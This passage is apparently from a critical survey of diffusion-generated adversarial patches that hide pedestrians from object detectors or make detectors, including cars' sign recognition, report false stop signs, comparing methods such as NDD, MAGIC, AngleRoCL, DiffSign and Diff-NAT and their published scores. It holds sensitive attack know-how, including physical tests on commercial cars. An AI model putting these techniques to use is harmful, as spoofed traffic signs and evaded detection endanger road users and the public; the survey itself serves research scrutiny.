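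The alignment losses of PG-ECAP would conflict with such a search, because the prompt alignment loss relies on the prompt's vectors staying fixed. If the search can change a word's vector, the maps for that word could stay close to the original ones while its meaning changes.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, found a middle route for textures that cover a whole car. They keep the vectors of the user's prompt, $F_{\text{txt}}$, and place an additional set, $F_{\text{adv}}$, beside them. The diffusion model (T2I) receives both:

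$$T_{\text{adv}}=\text{T2I}\big([\,\kappa(F_{\text{adv}}),\;F_{\text{txt}}\,]\big)$$

The search changes only the additional vectors, and $\kappa$ clips each of their numbers to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. With a small $\tau$ the prompt should dominate, and with a large one the additional vectors can override it. Lyu and colleagues tried five limits with the prompt "yellow black graffiti". They measured YOLOv3's AP on simulated cars and asked people to judge how natural the textures looked and how well they fitted the prompt:

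| Limit $\tau$ | AP | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.6 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 44.9 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 47.9 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 48.1 | 1.46 |
| None | 52.0 | 1.71 |

Lyu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength, but the figures show one only between limits of 0.1 and 0.5, where the attack gained 16 points and the texture lost 1.25 points of human approval. Beyond 0.5, looser limits made the attack weaker and the texture mostly worse. A looser limit still allows every solution that a tighter one does, so the optimiser must have done a poorer job of finding the best one, perhaps because extreme vectors produce pictures that respond erratically to further changes. The best limit also varies with the prompt, and they had to tune it by hand.

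The six prompts tested gave scores from 47.9 for the graffiti to 56.1 for zebra stripes, against 71.2 for a car with normal paint. The three abstract prompts scored about 3 points lower than the three that named objects or animals. The 8.2-point spread across all six is much narrower than the 36 points in Diff-NAT's ablation. The additional vectors may be part of the reason, since they let the search compensate for an unhelpful prompt, and a texture over the whole car gives it far more surface to change.

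In both experiments, the prompts differ in subject as well as wording. A designer who needs a patch for a forest has to choose among phrases that describe foliage, even if an astronaut would fool the detector better. Neither experiment measures how much attack strength varies among such phrases.

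## Patches made by prompting alone

The methods described so far use a prompt to control what a patch shows and a detector's gradient to make it adversarial. Sato, Yue and colleagues used only a prompt in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023). They asked text-to-image models for stop signs without their usual features, and object detectors often reported a stop sign anyway. They call this appearing, rather than hiding, attack the natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack.

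### Removing the features that people rely on

The prompt always names the object. It then changes one or more of four features that matter to human vision:

- **Shape:** "square stop sign"
- **Colour:** "blue stop sign"
- **Text:** "stop sign with 'hello' on it"
- **Pattern:** "stop sign with a checkerboard pattern paint on it"

Stop signs have 16 combinations of changed and unchanged features. Sato and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each combination with three diffusion models: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF. They ran five detectors on the pictures, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a detector reported a stop sign. The last column gives the share of people who said a DeepFloyd IF picture contained a stop sign.

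| Feature changed | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF | People, DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

The main result, in the row for text, is that detectors reported a stop sign in 88% of the DeepFloyd IF pictures with altered text, while 93% of people did not regard such pictures as stop signs. But a red octagon with "hello" on it still has the shape and colour of a stop sign. Detectors may give those two features more weight than the word, whereas people give the word more weight.

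Pictures with all four features changed are harder to explain this way, but the attack is much weaker with them. Its success also depends heavily on the detector. YOLOv5 detected a stop sign in 6% of these pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 and in none from the other two models.

Sato and colleagues repeated the test with fire hydrants and horses. Changing a hydrant's shape cut the detection rate for Stable Diffusion 2 images from 82% to 12%, while changing its colour left the rate high, at 94%. Detectors therefore do depend on some of the features that people use to recognise objects.

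### What the user study measured

Sato and colleagues recruited 82 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and asked them whether each picture contained the object. They saw three pictures for each prompt, all chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector. The 88% and the 93% therefore come from different sets of pictures.

Only 65% of answers were "yes" for photographs of real stop signs, perhaps partly because of how the question was worded. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused the question and gives it as "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" Someone who recognises a stop sign with "hello" on it as an altered stop sign could reasonably answer no, because it is not a real one. The 93% therefore shows that few people took the pictures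 for genuine stop signs, but the pictures may still have reminded them of one.

Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people, who answered "yes" 90% of the time for ordinary stop signs. For NDD pictures, the rate was 68% when the word "STOP" was still there and 26% when it was not, which confirms how much people rely on the word.

The hydrants give clearer evidence than the stop signs, because 88% of people recognised the real hydrants. When Sato and colleagues changed a hydrant's shape, colour and pattern together, only 2% of people saw a hydrant in the DeepFloyd IF pictures, but the detectors reported one in 47% of them. For the other two diffusion models, the detection rate was only 3% or 4%.

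### Non-robust features

Sato and colleagues suggest that diffusion models add details that detectors associate with the named object but people do not notice. The idea comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which divides the features a classifier can learn into robust and non-robust ones. Let $f(x)$ be a feature of the image $x$, and let $y$ be the correct label, either $+1$ or $-1$. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

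$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is also robust if it still agrees after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\ge 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any $\gamma\ge 0$. To show that such features carry real information, the 2019 paper built a training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels. The labels looked completely wrong to people, but a classifier trained on this set performed well on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that this account also explains why attacks transfer, since different models learn the same non-robust features.

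The 2019 paper also describes how to make a "robustified" training set, which contains mainly robust features. Sato and colleagues used this procedure to test their explanation. They took 500 crops of objects per class from COCO, the photograph collection used to train the detectors. They trained one classifier on the original crops and another on robustified versions, then tested both on the generated stop signs. If the NDD pictures depend on non-robust features, the robustified classifier should recognise fewer of them.

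| Diffusion model | Ordinary classifier, no change | Ordinary classifier, all four changed | Robustified classifier, no change | Robustified classifier, all four changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 80% | 66% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |

On average, the robustified classifier still labelled 61% of the altered pictures as stop signs, compared with 78% for the ordinary one. Most of the difference comes from DALL-E 2. Non-robust features can account for this 17-point gap, but much of the effect remains in a classifier trained not to rely on them.

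The other objects add little support. For hydrants from Stable Diffusion 2, the robustified classifier recognised slightly more of the altered pictures than the ordinary one did (42% against 38%). The test failed for horses because the robustified classifier recognised only 26% of the unaltered pictures.

"Robust" has two meanings here. In the 2019 paper, it refers to features that survive small changes to the pixels. Sato and colleagues also use it for the four features that their prompts change. A picture can lose all four and still contain features that are robust in the first sense, such as a flat plate on a pole beside a road. COCO has no category for road signs other than stop signs, so a detector trained on it may label any such plate a stop sign. Pictures from the prompt "blue square sign with 'hello' on it", which omits the word "stop", would help distinguish this explanation from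 the one based on non-robust features. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not settle the cause.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one model's weights rather than non-robust features. This poorly explains the NDD pictures, since several detectors with different designs make the same mistake.

Sato and colleagues also considered whether diffusion models and detectors make matching mistakes because they learned from the same photographs. They split three small image collections in half, trained a diffusion model and a classifier on each half, and checked how well each classifier recognised the pictures each diffusion model generated. Training on the same half made little difference. In CIFAR-10, the hardest collection, accuracy was 71% and 67% with a shared half and 64% and 67% without. This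 makes memorised photographs an unlikely cause. But the test used ordinary pictures with no features removed, and both halves came from the same collection, so the models could still have learned the same patterns from it.

Finally, Sato and colleagues printed 11 pictures on ordinary paper and held them in front of a parked Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign for 8 of them (73%). The researchers had picked the 11 for their high scores on other detectors, especially YOLOv5, so a picture chosen at random would probably do worse. The attacks were less reliable when the distance changed, so the researchers doubt that the attacks pose an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

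### Placing the pictures in a scene

The detection rates above come from whole generated pictures, in which the sign is usually large. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted the same pictures into a black image and into street photographs, at the same position and size. YOLOv5 generally detected fewer stop signs in the street photographs, for all 15 types of altered prompt. Detection also depended on the street scene. YOLOv5 detected one picture as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one street but missed it in another. Position made little difference to the results for large pictures but a good deal for small ones.

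MAGIC fits each patch to a photograph of the scene using three agents based on the language model GPT-4o. One writes the prompt for Stable Diffusion 2, another chooses the patch's position and size, and the third runs the detector and suggests changes. A separate language model scores how natural the placement looks. The process repeats until both the detector's confidence and this score are high enough.

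Xing and colleagues tested 50 patches in each of six street scenes on YOLOv5, RT-DETR and YOLOv10. The average success rate was between 79% and 91%, depending on the scene. Sato and colleagues' text-altered pictures, pasted at random positions, had average success rates between 40% and 50%, and two sets of patches from older optimisation methods had rates below 18%.

The comparison favours MAGIC because its loop tries again after a failure, while each NDD picture gets only one attempt. The effect of retrying can be estimated from the NDD results. If attempts are independent and a picture succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of three succeeds with probability

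$$1-(1-p)^3$$

The text-altered pictures succeeded in about 42% of attempts on YOLOv5, 62% on RT-DETR and 28% on YOLOv10. With three attempts, these rates become 81%, 95% and 63%, an average of about 80%. MAGIC's average over the six scenes is 84%.

The ablation also shows that success depends largely on feedback from the detector. In the first scene, the prompt-writing agent alone succeeded 3% of the time, and adding the placement agent raised this to 5%. With detector feedback instead of the placement agent, success was 45%, and the full system reached 81%.

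Another problem with using the detector's confidence as the goal is that the easiest way to make a detector report a stop sign is to draw one. MAGIC's instructions call for a picture that people would see as abstract art, but the check that ends the loop covers only the detector's confidence and whether the position and size look reasonable, so a picture of an ordinary stop sign could pass. Some of the prompts come close to requesting one. An example in the appendix of a later paper, *AngleRoCL*, specifies an octagon with a vivid red background and the word "STOP" in white letters. It is unclear how many of MAGIC's successes come from such prompts.

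In a small physical test, Xing and colleagues printed two patches for a bus stop and one for a road beside a college. YOLOv10 detected all three as stop signs, though generally with lower confidence than in the digital tests.

### Holding up across viewing angles

Drivers approaching a sign usually see it at an angle, but *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that NDD patches work best from the front and weaken towards the sides. Asking for robustness in the prompt made the patches less effective. With unaltered stop signs, starting the prompt with a request for detection from multiple angles lowered the average success rate across viewing angles from 60% to 34%.

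AngleRoCL instead learns the vector of a new word, written `<angle-robust>`, which anyone can then add to a prompt such as "a blue square stop sign". Diff-NAT also optimises a word's embedding, but it does so anew for each patch, whereas AngleRoCL trains one vector for use in many prompts. The objective is

$$\min_{F}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\lambda\,\max\big(0.8-\text{Det}(I_\theta),\,0\big)\Big]$$

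Here $F$ is the vector of the new word, $I_\theta$ is the scene with the patch turned to angle $\theta$, $\text{Det}$ is YOLOv5's confidence that the scene contains a stop sign, and $\lambda=10$. The loss is zero once confidence reaches 0.8, so training concentrates on the angles where the patch is still weak. Ji and colleagues used 39 prompts, nine angles from $-75$ to $75$ degrees and 50,000 updates, and left Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged.

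They measure success with an average over viewing angles,

$$\text{AASR}=\int w(\theta)\,\text{ASR}(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where the weights $w(\theta)$ add up to one. The digital tests cover angles from $-90$ to $90$ degrees, so no patch can reach 100%: near the ends of that range it is almost edge-on and barely visible. The printed tests stop at 70 degrees on either side. Both columns are averages over five detectors.

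| Patch | Digital, six scenes | Printed, one site |
|---|---|---|
| NDD | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| NDD with the learned word | 36.0% | 51.8% |
| MAGIC | 26.3% | 22.7% |
| MAGIC with the learned word | 32.5% | 65.9% |

The pictures in each pair used the same random seed and differed only in the added word, so the comparison isolates the word's effect well. The gains were larger in print, but the print tests used only 25 selected pairs, while the digital tests used 100 patches per method. The outdoor tests used ten patches per method at each of three sites, and the learned word again raised the average at all three.

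The benefit is greatest on YOLOv5, the detector used in training. For prompts that changed the sign's colour, YOLOv5's rate rose from 21% to 62%, while RT-DETR's stayed at about 72%. The rate also falls with distance. In a separate test of NDD patches without the learned word, the rate for patches with an altered shape was 52% when they covered 30% of the scene and 20% when they covered 5%.

As with MAGIC, no term in the objective keeps the patch from looking like a stop sign, so the learned word could improve detection partly by restoring features that the prompt was meant to remove, such as the red colour. Of the words Ji and colleagues checked, "red" had the vector most similar to the learned word's, but the similarity was only 0.11 and almost as high for "green" and "blue". Showing people the matched pairs would test this possibility more directly.

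### Compared with a gradient-based search

Ma and colleagues combined prompts like those of the NDD attack with a gradient-based search. Their method, DiffSign, changes the starting noise and the empty prompt's vectors, as AdvLogo does, but it aims to make a sign appear. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{sim}}+\lambda L_{\text{det}}$$

$L_{\text{det}}$ penalises low confidence in the target sign. $L_{\text{sim}}$ uses CLIP to compare the picture with the part of the prompt that describes the disguise, such as "with a ghost paint on it". When Ma and colleagues removed $L_{\text{sim}}$, success on stop signs rose from 82.2% to 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared. This supports the concern about MAGIC and AngleRoCL, because a search guided only by the detector's score can produce pictures that look more like the real object.

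The DiffSign paper compares DiffSign pictures with NDD pictures made from the same prompt. The pictures were shrunk to between 60 and 150 pixels wide, rotated by up to 15 degrees and pasted onto photographs without stop signs. Averaged over eight detectors, DiffSign succeeded in 82.7% of cases, while the NDD pictures succeeded in 45.8% with the word "STOP" and 15.3% without it. The gap was about as large on most of the seven detectors that DiffSign had not used in its search.

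DiffSign also worked when printed on posters 60 cm wide and filmed from up to 30 metres away. It succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall, though its success rate for the stop sign fell to 47.8% at night. Two commercial cars displayed the false signs in 97% of drives past them.

The methods need different kinds of access to the detector:

| Method | What it needs from the detector | What shapes the picture |
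|---|---|---|
| NDD | Nothing, though scores help to pick the best pictures | The prompt |
| MAGIC | Confidence scores in every round | Prompts that a language model rewrites |
| AngleRoCL | Gradients from one detector, during training only | The prompt and one learned word |
| DiffSign | Gradients for every new picture | The prompt, the starting noise and the empty prompt's vectors |
| PG-ECAP | Gradients for every new patch | The prompt and the starting noise |

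Prompting alone takes only a few seconds per picture and requires no knowledge of the detector. But it offers little control over the strength of the attack, because the attacker can only change the prompt or the random seed and try again.

Prompting alone also suits appearing attacks far better than hiding attacks. In an appearing attack, the prompt can name the object that the detector should report, and the diffusion model generates features associated with that name. No phrase describes a pattern that makes a detector miss the person wearing it. In AdvLogo's tests, for example, a dog picture made from the prompt alone was a much weaker attack than the optimised version.

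Success rates for the two kinds of attack cannot be compared directly because they define success in opposite ways. Let $s_j$ be the scores of the boxes around the patch or the person, and $\tau$ the detector's threshold:

$$\text{appearing: }\max_j s_j\ge\tau\qquad\qquad\text{hiding: }\max_j s_j<\tau$$

Raising the detector's confidence threshold makes an appearing attack harder and a hiding attack easier. When Xing and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.8, MAGIC's success in the first scene fell from 81% to 59%. The two attacks also have different baselines, because a plain grey square on someone's chest already hides some people from a detector, while a blank poster should almost never make one report a stop sign.

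The rates also count different things. The 88% for NDD is a share of generated pictures, many of which an attacker could discard after finding one that works. The rate for PG-ECAP's printed shirt is a share of video frames, so it measures how reliable a single patch is.

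## How well the patches work in digital tests

Most papers on hiding attacks use the same basic digital test. Researchers optimise a patch on the INRIA training photographs, paste it onto each person in the 288 test photographs, and measure the detector's average precision. But each team chooses its own labels, patch size, image size and copy of the detector, so scores from different papers often can't be compared directly.

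### What moves a score besides the patch

The choice of labels affects the scores slightly. Hu et al. and Lin et al. set the clean score to 100%, while Li et al. report a clean score of 91.5 on YOLOv5. Rescaling that clean score to 100 raises PG-ECAP's score on YOLOv5 from 16.00 to 17.5.

The controls differ much more. A plain grey square or a square of random noise involves no optimisation, so it should score about the same in any two tests that are set up alike:

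| Detector | Grey, Hu et al. | Grey, Li et al. | Random, Hu et al. | Random, Lin et al. | Random, Li et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 57.81 | 75.03 | 75.46 | 57.47 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 79.29 | 73.75 | 74.49 | 78.80 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 79.90 | 76.71 | 77.40 | 78.58 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 67.16 | 73.00 | 72.66 | 70.40 |

Hu's and Lin's random patches score within a point of each other on all four detectors, so the two teams probably ran nearly the same test. Li and colleagues ran a different test. Their grey patch scores 15 points lower than Hu's on YOLOv2 but 13 points higher on YOLOv4, so no single correction would convert one paper's scores into the other's.

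Patch size has an even larger effect. Hu and colleagues varied the size of a NAP patch relative to the person and measured YOLOv4-tiny's score:

| Patch scale | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 95.04 | 74.60 | 36.82 | 17.27 | 5.92 | 1.64 |

Increasing the scale from 0.15 to 0.25 lowers the score by 31 points, more than the gap between most competing methods. The headline NAP score on this detector, 8.67, is between the results for 0.20 and 0.25.

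BadPatch is even harder to compare with the others because Wang and colleagues report attack success rates instead of average precision, and run the detector on images 640 pixels wide instead of the usual 416.

### PG-ECAP against DAP and NAP

Li and colleagues compared PG-ECAP with DAP, which pulls the pixels towards a chosen picture, and with the GAN method NAP. These are white-box mAP50 scores:

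| Detector | PG-ECAP | NAP | DAP | Grey | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **9.70** | 17.73 | 27.74 | 57.81 | 57.47 |
| YOLOv3 | **35.12** | 47.73 | 42.19 | 79.29 | 78.80 |
| YOLOv4 | 40.76 | 64.16 | **20.09** | 79.90 | 78.58 |
| YOLOv5 | 16.00 | **5.95** | 10.26 | 79.95 | 79.18 |
| Faster R-CNN | **35.26** | 42.47 | 54.08 | 67.16 | 70.40 |
| DETR | 25.70 | 27.40 | **17.80** | 32.00 | 37.30 |
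| Average | **27.09** | 34.24 | 28.69 | 66.02 | 66.96 |

PG-ECAP has the best average, but it is the strongest attack on only three of the six detectors. Both rival methods beat it on YOLOv5, the detector Li and colleagues targeted with their printed shirt. Its 1.6-point lead over DAP also depends on including YOLOv2. Without that detector, DAP has the better average, at 28.9 compared with 30.6 for PG-ECAP.

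The results for DETR, a transformer-based detector, show why controls are necessary. PG-ECAP's patch lowers DETR's score to 25.70, but a grey square already lowers it to 32.00. The pattern therefore accounts for only 6 points of the drop, compared with 64 points on YOLOv5. It is unclear why DETR does so badly with a grey square. Deformable DETR, a later relative, still scored 73.49 with random noise in tests by Lin and colleagues.

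NAP looks weaker in this table than in its own paper. Hu and colleagues reported 12.06 on YOLOv2, 34.93 on YOLOv3 and 22.63 on YOLOv4, while Li and colleagues list 17.73, 47.73 and 64.16. The Faster R-CNN score is 42.47 in both papers, so Li and colleagues may have copied that figure and made new patches for the rest. The largest gap is on YOLOv4, where replacing 64.16 with 22.63 would lower NAP's average from 34.24 to 27.32, almost level with PG-ECAP. That substitution mixes two test set-ups, so it can't show that the methods are equal, but much of PG-ECAP's lead over NAP comes from NAP's poor YOLOv4 result.

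A somewhat fairer comparison measures each patch against the grey patch from the same test:

$$E=\frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{grey}}-\text{mAP}_{\text{patch}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{grey}}}$$

$E$ is the share of the grey patch's score that the pattern removes. The table takes each method's scores from its own paper, except that the DM-NAP column uses Hu's grey patch score because Lin and colleagues did not test a grey patch.

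| Detector | NAP | DM-NAP | PG-ECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 62% | 56% |
| YOLOv4 | 66% | 78% | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN | 31% | 39% | 48% |

On this measure, the three methods tie on YOLOv2, PG-ECAP leads on Faster R-CNN, and DM-NAP leads on the other two detectors. The measure can't correct for patch size, since a larger patch both hides more of the person and has more space for the adversarial pattern. Still, the results don't suggest that PG-ECAP is a stronger attack overall than the earlier diffusion method, which is not surprising because its alignment losses restrict the search for a patch.

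### Diffusion against the GAN

Lin and colleagues report that DM-NAP beats NAP on all six detectors for which both teams made patches. The margins range from 8 mAP points on YOLOv4 to 0.2 on YOLOv4-tiny (8.45 against 8.67). The smallest margin means little, because a score near 8.5 would have a standard error of about 1.6 points if mAP behaved like a simple proportion of 288 photographs.

Lin and colleagues also claim that their patches generalise better to other detectors, but the results in their table contradict this. The only NAP patch in the table, made against YOLOv4-tiny, averages 36.99 over nine detectors, while the DM-NAP patch made against the same detector averages 38.35. Only one of the ten DM-NAP patches has a better (lower) average than the NAP patch, at 32.35. Lin and colleagues optimised that DM-NAP patch against all nine detectors at once, so its average doesn't measure transfer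 to other detectors.

The tests included an unoptimised patch as a control, which most papers lack. It lowered the nine detectors' average score to 66.21, compared with 72.78 for random noise. A picture on someone's chest therefore lowers a detector's score by about a third even without optimisation, and only a drop below 66 is evidence that the optimisation worked.

### Transfer to other detectors

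A person hiding from a real camera would rarely know which detector it runs, so transfer tests are a better guide to practical risk than white-box tests. Li and colleagues optimised a patch against YOLOv5 and tested it on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, which scored 32.17, 56.43 and 49.30, an average of 46. The same patch lowered YOLOv5's score to 16.

Li and colleagues describe PG-ECAP's transfer as strong, citing the patch made against YOLOv4 as an example. Compared with the grey patch, it lowers YOLOv4's score by 39 points and the other three detectors' scores by an average of 31. The resulting scores, 40.76 for YOLOv4 and an average of 41.75 for the others, make the transfer look almost complete, but they are close partly because the white-box attack on YOLOv4 is weak and partly because YOLOv2, one of the other three, scores low with any patch.

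Averaging all the published pairs of detectors gives a broader picture:

| Method | Detectors | White-box average | Transfer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 6 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| DM-NAP | The same 6 | 18.2 | 45.2 |
| Diff-NAT | The same 6 | 14.7 | 36.6 |
| PG-ECAP | 4 | 25.4 | 47.2 |

DM-NAP, which replaces NAP's GAN with a diffusion model, is about 4 points stronger than NAP on the detector it was made for and about 2 points weaker on the others. The switch therefore improved the white-box attack but not transfer to other detectors. Diff-NAT, which lets the search change the patch's subject, does better at both.

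Transfer also varies greatly with the target detector. The eight DM-NAP patches made against other single detectors leave YOLOv4 with an average score of 60.6, only slightly below the 63.55 it gets with the unoptimised patch. Two of the eight do worse than the unoptimised patch. YOLOv4 is not especially robust, since the patch made against it brings its score down to 14.47, but it seems to have different weaknesses from the other detectors in the test.

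The garish patch that Thys and colleagues made against YOLOv2 in 2019 transfers far better than any of these. In Lin's table it leaves the other eight detectors with an average of 22.0, whereas DM-NAP's YOLOv2 patch leaves them with 44.9. The 22.0 is close to the average of 21.1 that DM-NAP's patches achieve over all nine detectors when each is tested on the detector it was optimised against. Lin and colleagues call the two methods comparable in attack strength, which overrates their own. Making a patch look natural seems to weaken it only a little against a known detector but a lot against an unknown one. One possible reason is that a search over all possible pixels can find shapes and colours that many detectors respond to, while a search limited to pictures of dogs finds only details that happen to work on one.

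### A transfer attack from 2026

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriPatch, a method designed to improve transfer. TriPatch optimises pixels directly, without a diffusion model, and attacks three stages of the detector at once. Its loss is a weighted sum of four terms. $L_{\text{det}}$ is the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person". $L_{\text{iou}}$ pushes boxes off their targets by penalising confident boxes that overlap the true ones. $L_{\text{nms}}$ penalises overlap among the most confident boxes, which interferes with the step that removes duplicates. $L_{\text{app}}$ keeps the patch's brightness and contrast printable.

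TriPatch averages 10.4 in white-box tests over eight detectors and 16.4 in transfer tests. Its targets include YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, which are newer than any detector used to test PG-ECAP, DM-NAP or Diff-NAT. Its transfer average is far below Diff-NAT's 36.6, even allowing for different test conditions.

Two inconsistencies in the paper are reasons for caution. The header of the results table puts the attacked detector in the rows, while the text puts it in the columns. The text is much more plausible, because if the header were right, a patch made against YOLOv2 would leave Faster R-CNN with a score of 1.15, while a patch made against Faster R-CNN itself would leave it with 28.40. With the attacked detector in the columns, patches made against other detectors leave YOLOv8 with an average score of 16.4, YOLOv9 with 20.0 and Faster R-CNN with 35.5. The overall transfer average is the same either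 way. The text also describes the attack as generally more effective on INRIA than on the photograph collection MS-COCO, but all eight white-box scores are lower on MS-COCO.

This method may also lower mAP without hiding people from the detector. If $L_{\text{iou}}$ pushes a box far enough off a person, the box counts as wrong and the score falls, even though the detector still reports someone there. Duplicate boxes that aren't filtered out count as false alarms, which also lower the score. The share of people with no box near them would better measure a hiding attack, particularly one that targets the boxes' positions.

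TriPatch does little to make its patches look natural, which its paper lists as a limitation. Its results therefore show that patches can transfer to recent detectors, but not that a patch depicting leaves or a dog can do so.

### Headline comparisons that mix different tests

Papers that introduce a new method often take the scores for competing methods from earlier papers. This saves a lot of computing, but it can mean comparing results from different kinds of test.

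Wang and colleagues report that BadPatch's success rate is 10.1 points higher than that of AdvYOLO, the patch of Thys and colleagues. However, they optimised BadPatch against the tested detector, while the AdvYOLO patch was made against another detector. A white-box patch ought to beat a transferred one, so the gap doesn't show that BadPatch is the stronger method. They also tested BadPatch on YOLOv10, YOLOv12 and RT-DETR. This covers recent detectors more widely than the tests of the other diffusion methods, but the results are again success rates, which do not convert to mAP.

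TriPatch's comparison table has the same problem. All of TriPatch's own scores in it are white-box. Five of the scores for UPC, a camouflage attack from 2020, match those of Hu and colleagues, who tested a UPC patch made against Faster R-CNN, so most of those five are transfer scores. All five NAP scores that appear in both papers are also identical. Hu and colleagues used images 416 pixels wide, while TriPatch's tests used 640.

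Yan and colleagues highlight Diff-NAT's score of 4.37 on YOLOv2, compared with 9.70 for the best earlier method, PG-ECAP. The 9.70 and the two PG-ECAP transfer scores beside it are the figures Li and colleagues published. YOLOv2 scored unusually low in Li's test, at only 57.81 with a grey patch. If the Diff-NAT test resembles Hu's, where YOLOv2 scored 72.66 with a grey patch, then Diff-NAT reduced the score from a higher starting point, and its lead over PG-ECAP on this detector would be larger than the published scores suggest. The Diff-NAT paper doesn't include a grey control, which would have settled this.

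The figures for YOLOv4-tiny are more of a puzzle. Yan and colleagues list 23.70 for NAP and 23.15 for DM-NAP, and 9.64 for their own method. The original papers give 8.67 and 8.45, which would put both older methods ahead of Diff-NAT. The scores of several other patches on YOLOv4-tiny differ too:

| Patch | Made against | Original paper | Diff-NAT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 23.70 |
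| NAP | YOLOv3-tiny | 18.61 | 31.62 |
| NAP | YOLOv4 | 50.04 | 58.23 |
| NAP | Faster R-CNN | 29.06 | 28.68 |
| DM-NAP | YOLOv4-tiny | 8.45 | 23.15 |
| DM-NAP | YOLOv3 | 36.05 | 40.95 |
| UPC | Faster R-CNN | 57.93 | 63.03 |

On the other five detectors, the NAP scores are identical in both papers, and the DM-NAP scores agree to within about a point. The papers therefore probably used the same patches but different copies of YOLOv4-tiny. Two copies can share a design but have different weights, in which case a patch optimised against one has to transfer to the other. That would explain why the two patches made against YOLOv4-tiny lost the most, about 15 points each. The new copy also seems harder to fool in general, since NAP's YOLOv3-tiny patch lost 13 points on it.

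Yan and colleagues cite the later conference version of the DM-NAP paper, which may be the source of the new figures. In its appendix, Lin and colleagues describe a new way of optimising the latent and say that their patches still beat NAP's, but they don't explain why the YOLOv4-tiny scores changed. The new optimisation can't be the cause, because NAP's scores changed too. If Diff-NAT's 9.64 is a white-box score on the new copy of YOLOv4-tiny and the scores of about 23 are in effect transfer scores, then Diff-NAT's 13-point lead on this detector comes mostly from comparing a white-box score with transfer scores.

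Diff-NAT's comparison with AdvLogo also looks unreliable. Yan and colleagues give AdvLogo a score of 78.17 in a white-box test on YOLOv4-tiny. Hu and colleagues got 64.74 on the same detector with a grey square and 75.74 with random noise. An optimised patch that does no better than noise suggests that the search went wrong, perhaps because the settings did not suit this detector.

Diff-NAT still beats DM-NAP by 6 points on both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in white-box tests. Its patches also transfer better on average, but not between every pair of detectors. For example, its patch for YOLOv3-tiny leaves YOLOv3 at 50.95, while NAP's leaves it at 28.81.

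### Other photographs and other poses

INRIA is a small collection of pedestrians, mostly upright and in plain view, and a patch's score can change a lot on other photographs. Yan and colleagues tested their YOLOv4 patches on three more sets:

| Photographs | NAP | AdvLogo | DM-NAP | Diff-NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 22.63 | 60.92 | 14.95 | 13.71 |
| COCO-Person | 33.56 | 50.51 | 28.32 | 25.79 |
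| CCTV-Person | 5.87 | 35.59 | 5.00 | 3.45 |
| Their own | 13.79 | 49.70 | 10.68 | 10.24 |

The methods rank in the same order on all four sets of photographs, but the choice of photographs affects the scores far more than the choice between DM-NAP and Diff-NAT. Diff-NAT leads by at most 3 points, while its own score ranges from 3 to 26 across the sets. Without a grey control patch for each set, the very low scores on the CCTV photographs could mean that these patches work well there or that any patch would.

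Hu and colleagues found something similar with MPII photographs of people running, walking and dancing. A NAP patch optimised on INRIA reduced YOLOv4-tiny's score on these photographs to 0.51, while one optimised on MPII itself reduced it only to 7.92. One would expect the MPII patch to work better, so the result suggests that scores depend heavily on chance in each search.

The standard test is also easy on the attacker because it pastes the patch flat onto the person, facing the camera. Hu and colleagues took the patch that scored 8.67 on YOLOv4-tiny and tested it under random changes:

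| Change applied in the test | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 8.67 |
| Creases | 12.77 |
| Blur | 12.92 |
| Rotation in the plane of the picture | 13.42 |
| Turning away from the camera | 26.25 |
| Shifted position | 30.15 |
| Partly covered | 34.92 |
| All of these | 63.37 |

With all the changes together, the patch scored about as well as a plain grey square does in the easy test. Training with the changes barely helped, giving a score of 60.44. Hu and colleagues suspect that the GAN's latent space is too limited, and Guesmi and colleagues concluded the same. A diffusion model might do better, but DM-NAP, PG-ECAP and Diff-NAT were not tested this way.

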